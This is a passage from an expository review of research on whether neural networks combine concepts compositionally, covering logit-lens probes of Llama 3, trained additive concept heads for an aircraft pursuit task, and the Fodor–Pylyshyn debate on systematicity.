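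Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the cases in which Llama 3 succeeded. They applied the model's final step to the activations of earlier layers to see which words those activations would produce. In the Spanish task, the English opposite usually appeared before the Spanish word. In the film task, the birth year appeared without the director's name. Both patterns could lead to correct answers, and the strength of the intermediate signal was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

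For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector that could be added to the question's vector to produce the answer's vector, and scored the result by cosine similarity on new examples. Across twelve tasks, the better this addition worked, the weaker the evidence of an intermediate step (r² = 0.65). Other models gave similar results.

A good match under addition suggested that the model was going straight from the film to the year rather than combining "director of" with "birth year of", which is nearly the opposite of what one might expect. The single vector represents the whole task and has no separate part for either step.

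The correlation could have another source. Birth years resemble one another more than Spanish words do, so a single vector might score well on the film task regardless of how the model computes the answer. An intermediate answer could also be present in a form that the method cannot detect, like the victim "dog" in the earlier example. Khandelwal and Pavlick reduce this second worry by reading the activations in another way and by intervening on them, and both checks supported their conclusions.

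### Training for additivity

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train a network to combine concepts additively. They leave an existing network's weights unchanged. A new encoder turns the network's last hidden layer into one vector per concept, and a new output layer, or head, computes the answer from those vectors alone. A vector's length represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents the form the concept takes in the situation.

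In one task, an aircraft follows another and the network controls its pitch and roll. Its nose points either ahead of the other aircraft ("lead pursuit") or behind it ("lag pursuit"), and it either climbs or dives. Besides training the new parts to do the task and recognise the concepts, Rountree and colleagues add penalties for violating these conditions:

- *Necessity:* if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents it as present should not change the output.
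- *Sufficiency:* the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- *Independence:* the effect of all the concept vectors together should equal the sum of their separate effects.

If h is the head, M the full set of concept vectors, M_j the set with only concept j switched on, and **0** the set with everything switched off, independence requires

$$h(M) - h(\mathbf{0}) = \sum_j \big[h(M_j) - h(\mathbf{0})\big]$$

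Suppose "lead pursuit" alone changes the pitch command by 0.3 and "climb" alone changes it by 0.4, but both together change it by 0.9. The separate changes add up to 0.7, so the discrepancy is 0.2, which training is meant to reduce.

In the aircraft task, the concepts that were present accounted for 94.5 percent of the measured effect on the output. The share was 88.1 percent without the penalties. For an earlier method it was 50.0 percent, the share expected if the effect were spread evenly over the four concepts. The earlier method had recognised the concepts with 91 to 98 percent accuracy, so its result is good evidence that a network can represent concepts accurately without using them as their labels suggest.

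Most of the improvement came from the new architecture, in which an absent concept has a vector close to zero. In a test on bird species, it reached 91.3 percent without any of the penalties, compared with 41.6 percent for an older design. A large causal effect also did not guarantee a meaningful label. When Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft task, the placebo accounted for 28 percent of the effect with the penalties and 98 percent without them.

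The training imposes additivity on the new encoder and head, so it doesn't show that the original network is additive. Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the parts they added. The training does show that a nearly additive head can perform the aircraft task from the original network's last layer about as well as a head trained without the penalties (the errors were 0.125 and 0.124). But the original network may combine the same information in some other way.

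Even for the new parts, additivity does not ensure that a concept makes the same contribution everywhere. The encoder computes each vector from the whole situation, so "climb" could contribute 0.4 during lead pursuit and 0.6 during lag pursuit. The contributions could add up exactly in both cases, but the contribution of "climb" would still vary with context, as Smolensky's coffee vectors did.

The necessity condition may even encourage such variation. If "climb" contributed 0.4 in every context, inserting its vector into a dive would change the output by 0.4, which training would penalise. Avoiding the penalty requires the vector to have less effect in dives than in climbs.

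The 94.5 percent describes how the variation is divided between present and absent concepts, but it does not show that any concept's contribution is stable either. To score "lead pursuit", Rountree and colleagues compare climbs with dives while lead pursuit continues, and measure how much its vector changes the output. A vector with exactly the same effect in both would score zero.

A better test would leave one combination out of the training. If the contributions are stable and additive, the output for lag pursuit in a dive should be

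$$\text{lag and climb} + \text{lead and dive} - \text{lead and climb}$$

when everything else about the situation stays the same. This is the same calculation as for the dog in snow. The published experiments include all four combinations in the data, and a driving task in the same study has only one concept present at a time, so it has nothing to combine.

### The dispute over systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people who understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that this *systematicity* is evidence that thoughts have constituents. They accepted that a neural network could implement a system with constituents, but doubted whether networks without such a system could explain systematic thought.

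Russin and colleagues are fairly optimistic about modern networks. They point out that language models write grammatical sentences and working programs, which people once thought required composition. They suggest that networks can acquire the ability to compose either from their architecture or from *metalearning*, in which a network practises on many small tasks and learns how to learn new ones. They think training on large amounts of text may have a similar effect.

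In the best-known metalearning experiment, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a network on 100,000 small problems. Each had its own invented language, with a few translated examples and new phrases to translate. They reported that the network generalised about as systematically as people. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They found that 179 of the 200 test problems reused a combination of rules from training, with only the words and symbols changed. They also ran the network ten times on each question, and on its three worst problems it answered 41, 52 and 54 percent correctly. In the worst one, it confused a word that meant "twice" with one that meant "three times".

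These errors are hard to reconcile with perfectly reliable rules, but they come from the problems the network did worst on and don't show how it solved the others. The overlap with training shows that the network could have relied on familiar patterns, but doesn't show that it did.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new combination. Vegner and colleagues use the philosopher Robert Hadley's distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A system has *weak* systematicity if it can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position. *Strong* systematicity also covers words in positions where they never occurred in training. For example, a network that has read about dogs only as biters would have to understand "man bites dog". It couldn't have learned a separate vector for "dog" as the victim, as a weakly systematic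 network could, so it needs something like the matrix B, which applies even to words it has never seen in that role.

Vegner and colleagues find that many standard tests require only weak systematicity. Strong systematicity is very hard to test in large language models because researchers seldom know everything in the training data. In the film task, for example, a model may have read a film's title and its director's birth year on the same page, so answering without the intermediate step does not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn.

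Good performance can also have an unexpected cause. In one test for animals, the animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a pair of different shapes. Later experiments found that some animals that seemed to understand "same" and "different" were responding only to how varied the items were. This strategy works on shapes they have never seen, so their behaviour generalises even though they have no concept of two things being the same.

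Defenders of constituents reply that a properly designed test would exclude such shortcuts, so a network could behave systematically on it only if its representations were systematic. Vegner and colleagues treat this as a claim to check by looking inside the network. They add that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

A network's failure on such a test is just as hard to interpret. When researchers changed the format of the answers in one language test without changing their meaning, the same networks did much better, so their original failures did not show that they lacked the relevant constituents.

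A 2024 study by Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues, which Vegner and colleagues cite, comes closest to separating matched content from systematic use. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that combined hidden variables in different ways. They could decode the variables from its activations, but the transformer failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded when they added another network that took the decoded variables as input, so the transformer had already represented the variables well enough for another network to combine them.
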